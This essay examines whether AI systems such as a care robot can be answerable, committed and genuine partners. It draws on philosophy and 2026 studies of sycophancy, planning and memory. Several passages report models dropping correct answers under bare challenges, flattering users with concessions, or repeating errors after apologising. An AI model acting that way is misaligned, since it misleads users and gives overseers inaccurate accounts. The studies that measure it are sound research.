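If a nurse gives a patient medication an hour late, her colleagues may ask why. She might explain that the patient had slept badly, or admit that she forgot. An agent is answerable if it is open to such demands and can meet them, either by justifying what it did or by accepting criticism and correcting itself. The day nurse can ask the care robot the same question, and its language model will nearly always produce a reply. It is less clear whether she is holding the robot to account or just adjusting it.

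### Resentment and management

The British philosopher P. F. Strawson, in *Freedom and Resentment*, imagined someone treading on his hand. It may hurt as much whether the person does it by accident while trying to help or out of contempt, but normally only the contempt provokes real resentment. We resent the attitude that an action shows as well as the damage it does.

Strawson distinguished two kinds of plea against resentment. "He didn't know" and "He was pushed" excuse a particular injury, but we could still resent the person on another occasion. "He's only a child" exempts the person altogether. We then take what Strawson called the objective attitude and see him as someone to be "managed or handled or cured or trained". We can talk and even negotiate with him, but we can only pretend to reason with him.

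A care robot that is late because a trolley blocked the corridor has an excuse, whereas "It's only a machine" exempts the robot from answering for what it does at all. Reward training is a form of management because it makes late doses less likely without anyone demanding anything of the robot. A nurse's complaint can be management too, if she makes it only because she has noticed that complaints change what the robot does.

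Darwall (2007), in *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint*, explains what a real complaint adds. If someone is standing on your foot, you could get him to see that you are in pain, perhaps just by groaning, so that he wants the pain to stop. Your pain would be a reason for anybody who could relieve it. Or you could demand that he move. This gives him what Darwall calls a second-personal reason, but only if you have the authority to make the demand and he is accountable to you for meeting it. Korsgaard, in *Autonomy and the Second Person Within*, points out that anyone who makes such a demand assumes they have this authority. A patient has it when she asks the robot for her own medication, but a visitor who orders the robot to hand over her medication does not.

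Darwall also describes a man who is careful never to step on anyone's foot but denies that anybody has the right to demand this of him, so he follows a norm without answering to anyone. A robot could be like this man, so good conduct alone does not show whether it is answerable.

When the nurse asks about the late dose, the robot should first recognise what she is complaining about and whether it is at fault. If it had a good reason for waiting, it should give that reason and stand by it, even if she is annoyed. If it had none, it should say so, put right whatever depended on the mistake, such as the time of the next dose, and do better the next day. Strawson thought that asking for forgiveness has this structure, since the person asking acknowledges that others could properly resent the attitude they showed, and repudiates that attitude for the future.

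### Commitment when the limits change

Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, proposes a way to test whether a system is committed to a norm without first finding beliefs inside it. He thinks finding such beliefs will remain infeasible for the foreseeable future. As with promises, conduct on one occasion doesn't show whether someone is committed. We can blame a driver who is committed to the speed limit but breaks it, and we don't praise an uncommitted driver for merely keeping to it. Following the philosopher Akeel Bilgrami, Fleig-Goldstein holds that a committed person is prepared to criticise herself after a failure, or to accept criticism, and to try to do better.

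His test looks at what a system does when its limits change. A limit is any material fact about the system that impedes its performance, such as a small memory, a low battery or a misleading sentence in a language model's input. For a given goal and environment:

best(L) = the strategy that achieves most, out of those possible for a system with limits L

A system has a "meta-reflective capacity" towards the goal if, when its limits change from L to L′, it then uses best(L′). The capacity is unbounded if this holds for every change, and bounded if it holds only for some. Fleig-Goldstein claims that this capacity is necessary and sufficient for commitment to the goal. For example, a rule of thumb for choosing chess moves may work very well for a program that can look five moves ahead, but less well for one that can look fifty ahead. If engineers extend the program's search and the program keeps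 the old rule, it lacks the capacity with respect to that change.

Suppose that the care robot's goal is to bring twelve patients their medication on time, and that three of them need it urgently.

| Change in the robot's limits | Robot that only conforms | Robot that passes the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | Serves all twelve on time | Serves all twelve on time |
| The battery allows only six visits | Serves the first six beds | Serves the urgent cases first and calls a nurse for those it cannot reach |
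| The camera fails | Stops at the first door | Identifies patients by scanning their wristbands |
| A bigger tray lets it carry more | Makes as many trips as before | Combines trips and saves power |

A record of ordinary mornings could not distinguish the two robots. Repainting the corridor would not either, because it does not change how hard the task is.

Commitments can also differ in strength. One vegan eats meat when she is very hungry and nothing else is available, another only when starving on a desert island, and a third would rather die. Fleig-Goldstein calls one commitment stronger than another if the limits that defeat it are a proper subset of those that defeat the other. This leaves many pairs of commitments unranked, such as those of a vegan who gives in only to hunger and one who gives in only to avoid an awkward dinner.

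The test can even distinguish breaking a norm from following a norm with an exception. Two people eat meat on the island, but only one of them thinks it wrong. If a drug increased their determination, the one who thinks it wrong might stop, whereas the other would carry on because she was already meeting her own standard. The same method could show whether a robot that skips its round during a fire drill is failing at its task or treating drills as an exception.

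How we should react to a failure depends on the limitation that caused it. A driver who misses a sign because another car is overtaking dangerously has an excuse. One who misses it because he is upset about work deserves a ticket, and one who repeatedly drives drunk should lose his licence. Fleig-Goldstein thinks these distinctions depend mainly on whether the agent can improve. In his example, GPT-3 would agree that 3 + 3 = 7 if a user insisted, while GPT-4 stuck to 6, which he counts as a real but limited commitment to norms of reasoning. By contrast, some image generators that were asked for a room without an elephant drew one, apologised, and then drew another.

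### Whether the test is sufficient

Some unlikely systems pass the test. Fleig-Goldstein accepts that a toaster would be committed to toasting bread if it worked unplugged, fetched bread when it was empty and ordered more when the bread ran out. He would even allow that a stream has a weak commitment to flowing downhill, since it finds a way round obstacles. But if a dam stops the stream, it has made no mistake. The definition requires a system to adapt successfully, but not to recognise when it has failed.

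Fleig-Goldstein considers a related objection about apologies. When users point out a serious error, language models often reply with something like "That's an excellent observation", as if the user had made a new point. He answers that meta-reflection is the capacity that lets a system see an error as an error. That seems to add something to the definition, because a robot can switch from its camera to a wristband scanner without registering that it has already given someone the wrong drug. We could make responding well to criticism part of the goal, but then the requirement would come from our choice of goal rather than from the definition, and a robot with a different goal could often pass the test without responding well to criticism.

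Another hard case is someone who recycles only to win people's trust and later deceive them. Fleig-Goldstein says this person is committed to recycling, as a means to the deception. That may be right about the recycling, but people who discovered the plan would resent the attitude behind it, and more recycling would not address their complaint.

Darwall's careful walker is the clearest counterexample. He might avoid other people's feet in the dark, on a crowded train and with a broken leg, and so pass the test easily, but he would still tell anyone who complained that it was none of their business. The capacity is therefore sufficient at most for commitment, and answerability requires something more. The capacity is much more convincing as a necessary condition, because an apology means little if the same mistake follows whenever the task gets slightly harder.

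### A lower bar

In *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, Gogoshin (2021) argues that responsibility does not require so much. Suppose a man breaks a promise to help a friend move house because he wants to see the end of a match. This was wrong whether or not the friend resents it, but the resentment gives the man a further reason to keep his promises, because disapproval stings. We rarely ask people why they did the right thing, and we cannot observe their motives. Gogoshin concludes that praise and blame regulate behaviour, and that the capacity they reflect and cultivate is only the capacity to behave reliably in line with moral norms. On this view, a robot with that capacity would meet the standard we apply to one another and belong to the moral community.

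This underrates how much we care about motives. The friend would stop resenting the man if he learned that an accident had closed the road, even though the man's absence was just as inconvenient. We often misjudge other people's reasons, but we look for them and change our reactions when we learn more. Misjudgment is less of a problem with robots, because we can use minimal pairs, cases that differ in only one fact, to find which fact made the difference.

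Gogoshin also holds that adults who consistently break moral norms lack the capacity for responsibility, even though we treat them as responsible. Fleig-Goldstein similarly regards persistent failure as incompetence, which may justify confining someone but not blaming them. Both views excuse the most hardened wrongdoers, whom most people consider the most blameworthy.

Even on this view, robots leave what Gogoshin calls a "blame vacuum", because they cannot feel guilt and nobody can really forgive them. The proposed remedy is to create institutions that would compensate victims and help wrongdoers make amends, or make amends on their behalf. These institutions might also help people whose addiction or illness prevents them from answering for themselves. The idea is sensible, but a robot that needs an institution to answer for it is not itself answerable, even if it behaves well.

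Löhr (2022), in *Robot rights in joint action*, makes a narrower claim about shared tasks. If Arnold and Anita are cooking soup together and Anita adds too much salt, Arnold is entitled to criticise her and expect an apology or an excuse. Löhr argues that we could reasonably describe the case in the same way if Anita were a robot without feelings, because criticism would still serve to tell a partner what one needs to keep cooperating. Arnold could not just complain to the manufacturer instead. An engineer could explain the algorithm, much as a neuroscientist might explain why a child spilled his milk, but only Anita could reply that she was going to add water later.

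Criticism can be useful merely as a way to manage behaviour, as when we scold a dog. Löhr requires more of his imagined "cooperobs", which must be able to tell justified criticism from unjustified, state their own conditions for cooperating, and refuse to continue if people ignore those conditions. A robot that gave in to every complaint would fail this standard as clearly as one that ignored them all. In one example, a household robot stops making sandwiches for a man who keeps pushing it, and starts again when he apologises.

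### Promises that nobody stands behind

Keshet thinks that language models cannot be responsible at all. His argument runs as follows:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can bear commitments. Someone who hurts a bystander during an epileptic seizure has not committed himself to anything, so we do not blame him.
2. Bearing commitments requires states that are about something for the agent itself, and the capacity to take one's actions as one's own.
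3. This kind of agency is the free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Language models lack it.
5. So they are not responsible for what they produce.

In support of the fourth step, Keshet says that a model may assert that people ought to keep their promises and later justify breaking them, without being able to reconcile the two or treat either as binding. People contradict themselves too, and anyone can show a model both answers and ask it to reconcile them. Keshet would reply that even a perfect reconciliation shows only that the model functions like someone with commitments, not that it owns any. But if no conduct could count as evidence of ownership, we could not establish it in other people either. Part of the objection still holds, because owning a promise partly means letting it determine what one does later, and a system may retain nothing of a promise an hour after making it.

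In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr asks who is responsible when a chatbot breaks a promise. He imagines a home assistant that learns from its owner, promises to buy a new product as soon as it goes on sale, and fails to do so. Many philosophers say that a chatbot speaks as a proxy for the company behind it. Löhr agrees about ordinary orders. If a customer pays for chocolate, the company owes it to her. But the company does not know why the assistant failed to buy the new product. It can only check that the program works, and a program that is still learning can make mistakes while working properly.

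He compares this with a lift described by the philosopher Andreas Matthias in 2004. The lift learned the traffic patterns of an office building and left an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could neither predict nor control this. Some critics say that such a case is just an accident, for which we should not expect to find anyone responsible. A broken promise is harder to dismiss as an accident, because whoever makes a promise owes something to a particular person, and it is hard to say what a promise would be if nobody owed anything. Löhr concludes that we must either extend our notion of responsibility to chatbots or admit that they never promise anything, in which case we have no words for what they do. He prefers to extend the notion.

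The company could instead take on the promise. Employers sometimes honour promises that they could not have predicted and that their staff had no permission to make. A company that sells an assistant has some control over whether the assistant makes promises, and can prevent them or guarantee to keep them. The excuse that the system is still learning is also weaker for models whose weights stay fixed after release. Until a company accepts this role, the gap that Löhr describes is real, and a guarantee would not close it completely, because the owner might get her money back but still not learn why the assistant let her down.

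### What models do when challenged

A cooperob has to know which criticisms to accept. Factual questions are a simple way to test this, and they involve a kind of accountability. Darwall says that we normally have no standing to demand that others reason logically, but that we do when we are working out together what to believe. A bare "Are you sure?" gives a model a reason to check its answer, but little reason to abandon a correct one. An answerable model should respond to a good argument without giving in to a bare challenge, so we need to measure how often it changes its answer in response to each.

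Models have often responded badly to challenges that give no reason. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which the question "are you sure?" changed an average of 46 percent of answers across ten models and seven tasks, including changes for the better. *PRISM-VLM* (2026) counts only answers that were initially correct. The 42 compact text-and-image models it tested dropped 20.0 percent of these at the first request to reconsider and kept only 64.3 percent through two requests.

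Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, measured how often models abandoned right answers and how often they corrected wrong ones. Four small open models answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU and ARC-Challenge, two standard sets of exam questions. The user then replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The models could write a reply of limited length before giving a final answer.

| Model and questions | Longest reply allowed | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
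|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 tokens | 8.4% | 12.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 tokens | 13.6% | 43.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 tokens | 13.0% | 21.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 1,024 tokens | 12.6% | 43.1% |
| OLMo-2-7B, MMLU | 1,024 tokens | 19.7% | 33.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC-Challenge | 1,024 tokens | 3.6% | 49.6% |

With room to think, the models corrected many more of their mistakes. The overall effect on accuracy also depends on how many answers were right at first. If a is the share of right answers, k the rate of abandoning them and c the rate of correcting wrong ones, then:

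change in accuracy = (1 − a)c − ak

Qwen3-4B got 660 of 1,000 MMLU questions right at first. With long replies, it corrected about 147 of its 340 wrong answers and changed about 90 of its 660 right ones, a net gain of 57. At the same rates, a model that started with more than 76 percent right would have lost accuracy.

Each question had four options, so a model that dropped every wrong answer and picked another at random would be right a third of the time. The Qwen models beat this rate when they wrote long replies, so their corrections were not just random switching. OLMo-2 only matched it. OLMo-2 also opened 80 percent of its replies with a concession, such as an apology, but abandoned fewer than 20 percent of its right answers, so these concessions were a poor guide to whether it had changed its answer.

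Lee's challenge contained no argument, so the experiment shows how often models correct themselves when they think again, and leaves open how often a good argument would persuade them. The 43 percent is a baseline for measuring that:

effect of the argument = corrections after a good argument − corrections after a bare challenge

If a sound argument led Qwen3-4B to correct 45 percent of its mistakes, the argument's content would have contributed almost nothing. A bad argument of the same length would also be a useful control. The household-task model usually acted on bad arguments in its own reasoning, so it would probably do well on good ones too.

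It has proved difficult to make models resist pressure without also making them stubborn. Lee told Qwen3-4B not to change its answer without a reason, but this had no measurable effect when replies were short. When the model had to answer without any reasoning, altering its internal activity reduced caving from 6.1 percent to zero, but also reduced corrections from 13.8 to 1.5 percent.

Larger models vary a great deal in how readily they change a verdict when challenged. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, gave eleven commercial models 240 short moral stories, challenged their verdicts, and compared the results with reruns that left out the challenge. When the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38.1 percentage points more often than in the reruns. A hedged challenge that offered no opinion added only 4.7 points. For Claude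 Haiku 4.5, the opposite opinion added 13.1 points and the hedged challenge added 21.7. Neither challenge affected Claude Opus 5's verdicts.

Some of this movement is reasonable, because another person's opinion is evidence, though weak, and should count for more when a case is finely balanced. The effects were about 40 points larger in the stories on which a model's own verdicts were most divided. But Claude Sonnet 5 also moved by 17.5 points on stories where it had given the same verdict every time. When the pressure came in a single turn, the five models in *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) yielded more often to a statement (57.9 percent) than to authority (45.1 percent), although an authority's view is usually better evidence.

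Huang and Zhang do not treat the stories' consensus verdicts as the truth, so their figures measure whether models changed their answers, not whether the answers were wrong. The researchers also used arithmetic problems, on which one model reworked the calculation and corrected itself, while another abandoned right answers without showing any working. Two models could therefore change their answers equally often even though only one was checking them. Firmness is just as ambiguous. Although Claude Opus 5 was right not to give in to challenges that contained no argument, a model that ignored every challenge would have done the same.

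### After the conversation ends

An apology also concerns future conduct, and a model often loses a correction when the conversation ends. The robot might give the nurse an excellent answer on Monday and still deliver another dose late on Tuesday.

Fleig-Goldstein sets aside permanent changes to a model's weights. He asks what a deployed model can do with the text it has, and compares its earlier training to a person's evolution and upbringing. This is a fair way to test the model's current commitments. It is less suited to testing answerability, because adults normally remember a correction without repeating their upbringing.

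A saved memory can carry the correction over, and Löhr's household robot needs one to remember who pushed it and who has apologised. But memory preserves bad corrections as well as good ones. If the robot abandons a right answer under pressure on Monday and saves the change, it will start Tuesday with the wrong answer even if no one presses it again. Memory therefore makes it more important that a model can tell a good objection from mere insistence.

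Developers can also collect complaints and retrain the model, which lasts longer and changes every robot that runs on it. But the developers decide which complaints are justified, and the robot that the nurse criticised plays no part in that decision. If she wants this kind of change, she could just as well complain to the developers. In Strawson's terms, they are training the robot rather than reasoning with it.

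## Reacting to the present and acting into a shared future

When the day nurse accepts the robot's apology for Monday's late dose, she starts to count on the robot for Tuesday. Whether she can depends on how its behaviour relates to the future. The robot might only react to its present situation, or it might predict what will happen, or plan by comparing possible actions. People who work together also do something that seems to go beyond planning. They act towards a shared future that they keep open, relying on each other while both still have a say in what they are trying to achieve.

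### From reacting to planning

In the 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks set out to show how much a robot could do without an internal model of the world. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), he described Herbert, a robot that wandered around offices collecting empty drink cans. Herbert had no plan for doing this. When its wheels stopped, its arm began to move. When something came between its fingers, its hand closed, and then the arm drew back. The hand would close in the same way however the can got there, so people could hand Herbert a can and it would look like cooperation.

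Herbert was a reactive system. Its present input and state determined what it did, and it had no representation of the future. Its policy, π(a | s), depended only on the current state s.

A reactive policy can still look far-sighted. Suppose the care robot earns 1 point for each delivery and loses 10 if it runs flat on the way back. At 20 percent charge, the chance of running flat is 30 percent, so one more delivery is worth 1 − 0.3 × 10 = −2 points on average. Reward training makes that choice less likely, and the robot learns to drive to the charger instead. After training, it need not consider what would happen if it carried on, because the gauge reading triggers the trip to the charger, much as the closing hand made Herbert's arm draw back.

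We can test whether a robot looks ahead by changing what it will face later while keeping its present situation the same. Suppose the staff move the charger to the far end of the building and tell the robot. A planning robot will set off earlier, while a reactive one will still leave at 20 percent charge and may run out of power on the way. The change has to be unlike anything in training, because a reactive policy could have learned a different threshold for each position of the charger. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) makes a similar point about systems that predict the results of their actions. With enough data, an ordinary model can learn to predict these results correctly, so knowledge of causes should help most when data are scarce or the actions are unfamiliar.

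Predicting is not yet planning either. A flashing battery light is a good sign that the robot will soon stop, but nobody can stop the robot by switching on the light. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes P(y | x) for the probability of y when we observe x, and P(y | do(x)) for the probability of y when someone brings x about. A planner needs to know P(y | do(x)), because it has to work out what its own actions would lead to. It can then choose among whole sequences of actions that it represents:

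plan = the sequence a₁, a₂, …, aₙ with the best predicted outcome

In *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning* (2026), for example, a language model plans before it acts by searching through imagined states to predict where each series of steps would lead.

### What a plan adds to a prediction

You can predict that you will stay up too late even if you don't intend to. If you then go to bed early, your prediction was wrong, but you have not failed at anything. But if you intend to be in bed by eleven and are still on the sofa at midnight, your behaviour needs to change.

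The philosopher Michael Bratman developed the best-known account of this difference in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). *How Systems Treat Intent* (2026) explains that, on his view, we weigh desires against one another, whereas an intention settles what we will do, resists reconsideration and constrains our further plans. If the nurse decides on Monday to move a heavy table to the day room at three on Tuesday, she stops asking herself whether to move it. She would not normally reconsider if she had a slightly better idea on Tuesday morning. She also turns down a meeting at three and has to find somebody to help her carry the table.

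These features are useful because nobody has time to decide everything afresh at every moment, a point that *Proactive AI* (2026) takes from Bratman's work. But agents must also be able to reconsider their intentions. The computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque proposed that an agent should keep an intended goal until it believes the goal is achieved, unachievable or no longer relevant. For example, the nurse should drop her plan if the day room floods.

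Many planning robots have less stable plans than this. They choose the best sequence, take the first step and then choose again. If the route through the lounge scores 10.0 and the route through the hall scores 9.9, small changes in the scores could make the robot turn back and forth. That is dangerous if someone is holding the other end of a table. Engineers can make plans more stable with a rule such as:

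change plans only if value of new plan − value of current plan > κ

The larger κ is, the less readily the robot reconsiders its plan. It would also need to turn down tasks that conflict with the plan and look for ways to carry the plan out.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* used a model's internal activity near the end of its reasoning to estimate how strongly the model favoured one action. The estimates had a correlation of 0.77 with the true values, although the length of the reasoning alone gave 0.64. Strongly favouring an action at one moment is not the same as intending it, because an intention has to last and a model can drop the action when the next message arrives.

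### Planning inside language models

A language model can write out a plan and then follow it, because its own text becomes part of its input. So it may be less reactive than Herbert, even though it writes one token at a time. It is harder to tell whether the network represents later words before writing them.

Researchers have used rhyming couplets to test whether language models plan ahead. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) uses the opening line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". A model that improvises writes the next line word by word and picks a rhyme only at the end, while a model that plans picks "rabbit" first and writes a line that leads to it. Researchers at Anthropic found in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku planned. The word "rabbit" was active in the network before the model began the line, and changing this activity changed both the rhyme and the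 words leading up to it.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, count a model as planning only if its representation of a later word has two effects. The representation must cause the model to write that word (forward planning) and also make it choose earlier words that fit (backward planning). They tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion weights on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where a model that is going to write "accountant" should first write "an". The smallest models always wrote "a". The largest wrote "an" in more than 80 percent of the cases that called for it, and did so less reliably when the researchers switched off its representation of the planned word.

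The same models planned much less in couplets. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the rhyme that the largest models had stored at the end of the first line, the second line ended in the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time. But the words before the new rhyme did not lead up to it any better than the original words had.

A model can also store information that looks like a plan but has little effect on what it writes. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, could read the coming rhyme from the activity of several large models at the line break in a couplet. They then replaced this activity with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63 percent of the completions switched to the other rhyme, but in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost none did. Those two models kept relying on the last word of the first line and made little use of what they had stored at the line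 break.

Other researchers have found planning to be more widespread. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of both forward and backward planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. The studies may disagree partly because they use different tests of whether earlier words prepare for the rhyme. How far ahead a model plans also depends on the task. In *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), models producing strings from a simple grammar planned only a few tokens ahead, while models that had to find a path prepared for much later tokens.

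Hanna and Ameisen suggest that prediction training does little to encourage planning. During this training, the human text always supplies the next word, so a model that wrongly predicts "a" still gets "an" before it has to predict "accountant". A model that learns by acting has to continue from its own earlier choices, which may encourage more planning. All these open models are also much smaller than the leading ones, and planning increased with size in the Qwen-3 models. At least some language models are therefore not purely reactive, but a plan for a rhyme lasts for one line and nobody else relies on it.

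### Acting together

Suppose the nurse asks the care robot to take the other end of the table. Brinck and Balkenius (2018), in *Mutual Recognition in Human-Robot Interaction*, note that when two agents carry an object together, each agent's movements have to depend on the other's. A robot could do this by reacting to the forces it senses through the table. It would be adjusting to the nurse very precisely, but that might not be enough for the two to be carrying the table together.

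On Bratman's account, two people share an intention to carry a table when three conditions hold:

1. Each intends that they carry the table together.
2. Each intends to do this partly because of the other's intention, and by means of plans that fit together.
3. All of this is out in the open between them.

The intentions interlock because each refers to the other. The partners need not have the same reasons, but their plans must mesh, so they cannot plan to take the table through different doors. Bratman also rules out coercion. Strasser and Wilby illustrate this in *The AI-Stance* with two people making hollandaise sauce, one of them at gunpoint. Their actions may fit together perfectly, but they are not collaborating.

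The philosopher Margaret Gilbert thinks that interlocking intentions don't account for what people acting together owe each other. If two people are out for a walk and one strides ahead without a word, the other is entitled to object. But a person can normally give up a personal intention at will, so personal intentions alone wouldn't justify the objection. Gilbert concludes that the walkers have made a joint commitment, which neither may cancel alone. Each owes it to the other to keep walking together or to ask to be released.

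Bratman replied that shared intentions usually bring obligations but need not. Two people might sing a duet on the understanding that either can stop at any time. That seems right about the duet, but people who carry heavy furniture rarely have such an understanding. The disagreement matters for robots because Bratman's conditions mostly concern how the partners' plans relate to each other, which engineers could try to reproduce. Gilbert's account also requires that the partners have a claim on one another.

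Joseph Rouse, a philosopher of science, thinks that even the aim of a shared activity may still be open. In *Social Practices and Normativity* (2007), he argued that neither a regular pattern of behaviour nor a past agreement fixes what a practice requires. Participants respond to what others have done, and later participants take up or correct those responses, so what is at stake in the practice is still being settled. If nurses once treated waking every patient at seven as good care, a nurse who lets an exhausted patient sleep is helping to settle what good care will be, and her colleagues may follow her example or argue against it.

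A robot that learns only from records of past nursing can continue nursing as it was practised. To take part in the practice in Rouse's sense, it would also have to propose changes, respond to objections, and have colleagues who treated its proposals as contributions. A language model may already be able to do the first two, but the third depends on its colleagues.

### The table and the low battery

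Suppose the nurse and the robot are halfway down the corridor when the robot's battery runs low. The charge will last two more minutes, and the day room is three minutes away. The table shows how three robots would probably behave.

| What happens | Reactive robot | Planning robot | Jointly committed robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| The charge will not last | Carries on until the gauge reaches its limit | Works out that it cannot finish and chooses a place to stop | Works this out and warns the nurse at once |
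| It has to stop | Stops, perhaps in a doorway | Lowers its end at the place it has chosen | Asks the nurse to release it, and they lower the table together |
| The nurse asks for 20 more seconds | Responds only if training covered such requests | Holds on if this leads to a better outcome | Holds on if it can, because she is relying on it |
| The table is on the floor | Drives to the charger | Comes back if moving the table is still its task | Finds someone to take its place, or tells her when it will be back |

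The observable differences are the warning, the request for release and the repair, though a good planner might do all three if they served its goal. For example, it might warn the nurse because a surprised nurse could drop the table. The difference is clearer when silence would not hurt the planner's goal. Suppose the table is already safely on the floor, and the robot's only goal is for it to arrive undamaged by the evening. A planning robot could leave without speaking, but a jointly committed robot would still speak to the nurse because she is waiting for it.

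Engineers could also program the warning directly. In Cohen and Levesque's theory of joint intention, a partner who privately concludes that the shared task is over still has the goal of letting the others know. A robot with this rule would warn the nurse even when nothing else in its plan required it. Bratman's and Gilbert's accounts do not settle whether the rule amounts to a commitment or only imitates one.

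The nurse and the robot might also disagree about where to leave the table. The robot suggests the corridor, and she objects that it would block the fire exit. The robot could simply accept the correction and add the exit to a list of forbidden places. If it also pointed out that the residents need the table for lunch, and that the dining room they have just left would do, it would be helping to decide what the job is, which is closer to what Rouse describes.

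### What happens when people work with robots

*Commitments in Human-Robot Interaction* (Fernandez Castro, Clodic and colleagues, 2019) presents a scheme for robots that manage commitments. It distinguishes two kinds of expectation. If your friend always orders a beer and today orders tea, you may be surprised, but you have no complaint. If she promised to meet you and does not come, you can demand an explanation. A robot that only predicts what its partner will do has the first kind of expectation. To manage commitments, it must also register when either of them has let the other down.

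Their example is Rackham, a robot that guided visitors around a space museum between 2002 and 2005. If a visitor stops following, the robot should stop, look back and ask whether everything is all right. If the robot has gone too fast and the visitor calls "Wait for me!", it should apologise and slow down. Fernandez Castro and colleagues had not built this scheme. The original Rackham used commitments mostly when setting up the task, and its designers found that it also had to keep showing visitors that it knew where they were.

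Some evidence suggests that people feel committed to robots. In 2019 Marcell Székely and colleagues asked people to play a version of the video game Snake with what they believed was a humanoid robot. Each round became increasingly boring, and the players could end it by pressing a button. They persisted longer when the robot seemed to have put effort into the game. In a 2020 talk for the Collective Intentionality conference's symposium *Norms and commitments in human-robot cooperative interactions*, John Michael, one of the researchers, suggested that a sense of commitment could also make people more patient when a robot works badly and more willing to teach it. This work is about how people feel, and a person can feel committed to a partner that has no commitments of its own.

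People react differently when a robot tries to repair a mistake. When the robot in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) admitted a mistake and asked for help, one participant was "willing to help fix it and more sympathetic towards it", while others began to doubt its competence. Checking with a partner can also be a burden. Participants in *Grounding and Communication Effort in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) welcomed a robot that confirmed what they wanted when a misunderstanding would be serious, as in a medical task, but when little was at stake, even watching it check felt like work. A robot that asked the nurse for permission at every step would be tiresome, so a good partner has to judge when she needs to know.

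Acting further ahead can make a robot a worse partner. *Learning to Assist* (2026) tested a learned robot policy at the point where it might hand over an object, next to a person who was doing nothing, in eight five-minute trials per setting. The robot sometimes handed the object over too early, which the paper calls a false commitment. This generally happened more often when the robot carried out longer series of movements before choosing new ones. Adding a control method that steered the robot back towards a waiting position greatly reduced the problem. The robot needed to keep responding to its partner as well as prepare its movements in advance.

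### Unequal partners

A father and a two-year-old can carry a shopping bag together. The father decides where they are going and takes most of the weight. The child may not understand what a commitment is, but it would be odd to say that the father is carrying the bag alone. Strasser and Wilby similarly use the abilities of infants to argue against theories on which only beings with a rich set of beliefs can act together. They propose that some artificial systems have a minimal kind of agency within the tasks they were designed for, and that people can act jointly with them on unequal terms.

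The robot could keep track of its battery, warn the nurse in time and hold on until the table was safe, while the nurse decided what the task was for and answered to the residents if the table blocked their way. This is a reasonable description of what they do together, but it does not quite give them a joint commitment in Gilbert's sense. The robot should not leave without the nurse's release, but it is doubtful that she needs the robot's, since it is unclear whether she can owe a robot anything. The commitment then looks more like a one-sided promise, perhaps made by the care home rather than the robot.

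Hakli, in *Social interaction with robots*, denies that robots can enter social commitments, because they are not fit to be held responsible. But he thinks people can take a "social stance" towards them, treating them as partners because this helps everyone coordinate. Hakli and Seibt, in *Sociality and Normativity for Robots*, describe a related proposal by Alessandro Salice and John Michael to design robots that lead people to act as if there were commitments. Such robots might bring many of the practical benefits of commitments, such as predictability. But they could also lead the nurse to trust a robot that will let go of the table as soon as its program changes.

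Johanna Seibt distinguishes five ways of realising part of a social process, including mimicking, imitating and replicating it, rather than simply dividing interactions into real and pretended. On her account, the nurse could take part fully while the robot realised only some of the process. This allows for many kinds of unequal partnership, but we cannot tell from it which parts of the process a joint commitment requires.

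### Bickhard on genuine and simulated sociality

Mark Bickhard argues that present robots only simulate being social. His argument, as Hakli and Seibt summarise it, runs roughly as follows:

1. Some systems exist only as long as they keep themselves going. A living cell, for example, has to keep taking in energy and repairing itself.
2. For such a system, processes can work well or badly, depending on whether they help to maintain it. This is the most basic kind of norm.
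3. Social life rests on conventions that solve problems of coordination. Agents often arrive at these without any reasoning beforehand.
4. To take part in these conventions, an agent needs a stake in the world, because its interests drive it to establish social relations and repair them.
5. Having a stake requires the kind of organisation that living systems have.
6. Present robots lack this organisation, so they are not genuine social agents.

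The conclusion applies only to present robots. Bickhard allows that a robot with the right organisation could be genuinely social. He also considers the objection that a good enough simulation would be the real thing, just as simulating a running program amounts to running it. He replies that simulated sociality might fall short in other ways, especially in how it can develop over time. In another paper, Bickhard says that a human being develops into a social person by growing up among others, whereas a social insect such as a bee remains a biological being however complex its hive becomes.

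In *Social Ontology as Convention*, Bickhard builds social reality out of interlocking conventions. A cell that stops maintaining itself falls apart, while a robot that runs flat, even one that looks for its own charger, stands undamaged until someone plugs it in. Bickhard is therefore pointing to a real difference in what each has at stake, but it is less clear that this difference matters for carrying a table. A robot can have expectations about its partner and adjust them when they prove wrong, whether or not its own existence depends on the result. Bickhard's argument needs a further reason to think that repair driven by training is only a copy of repair driven by interests. The strongest support for the argument is that training can remove a robot's tendency to repair a relationship without the robot losing anything.

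### Remembering to act

A commitment is worth little if the agent forgets it. Psychologists call the ability to carry out an intention at the right later moment prospective memory. Liu and Gabriel (2026), in *PM-Bench*, tested it in language model agents over a simulated week. The agents had to keep up an ongoing activity and notice when a postponed task was due. Among eight models in eight configurations, the best was an agent running on GPT-5.4, with an F1 score of 65.1 percent. This score combines two rates:

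F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the agent's actions that were due, and recall is the share of due actions that it performed. An agent that always reminded everyone of everything would have perfect recall but poor precision.

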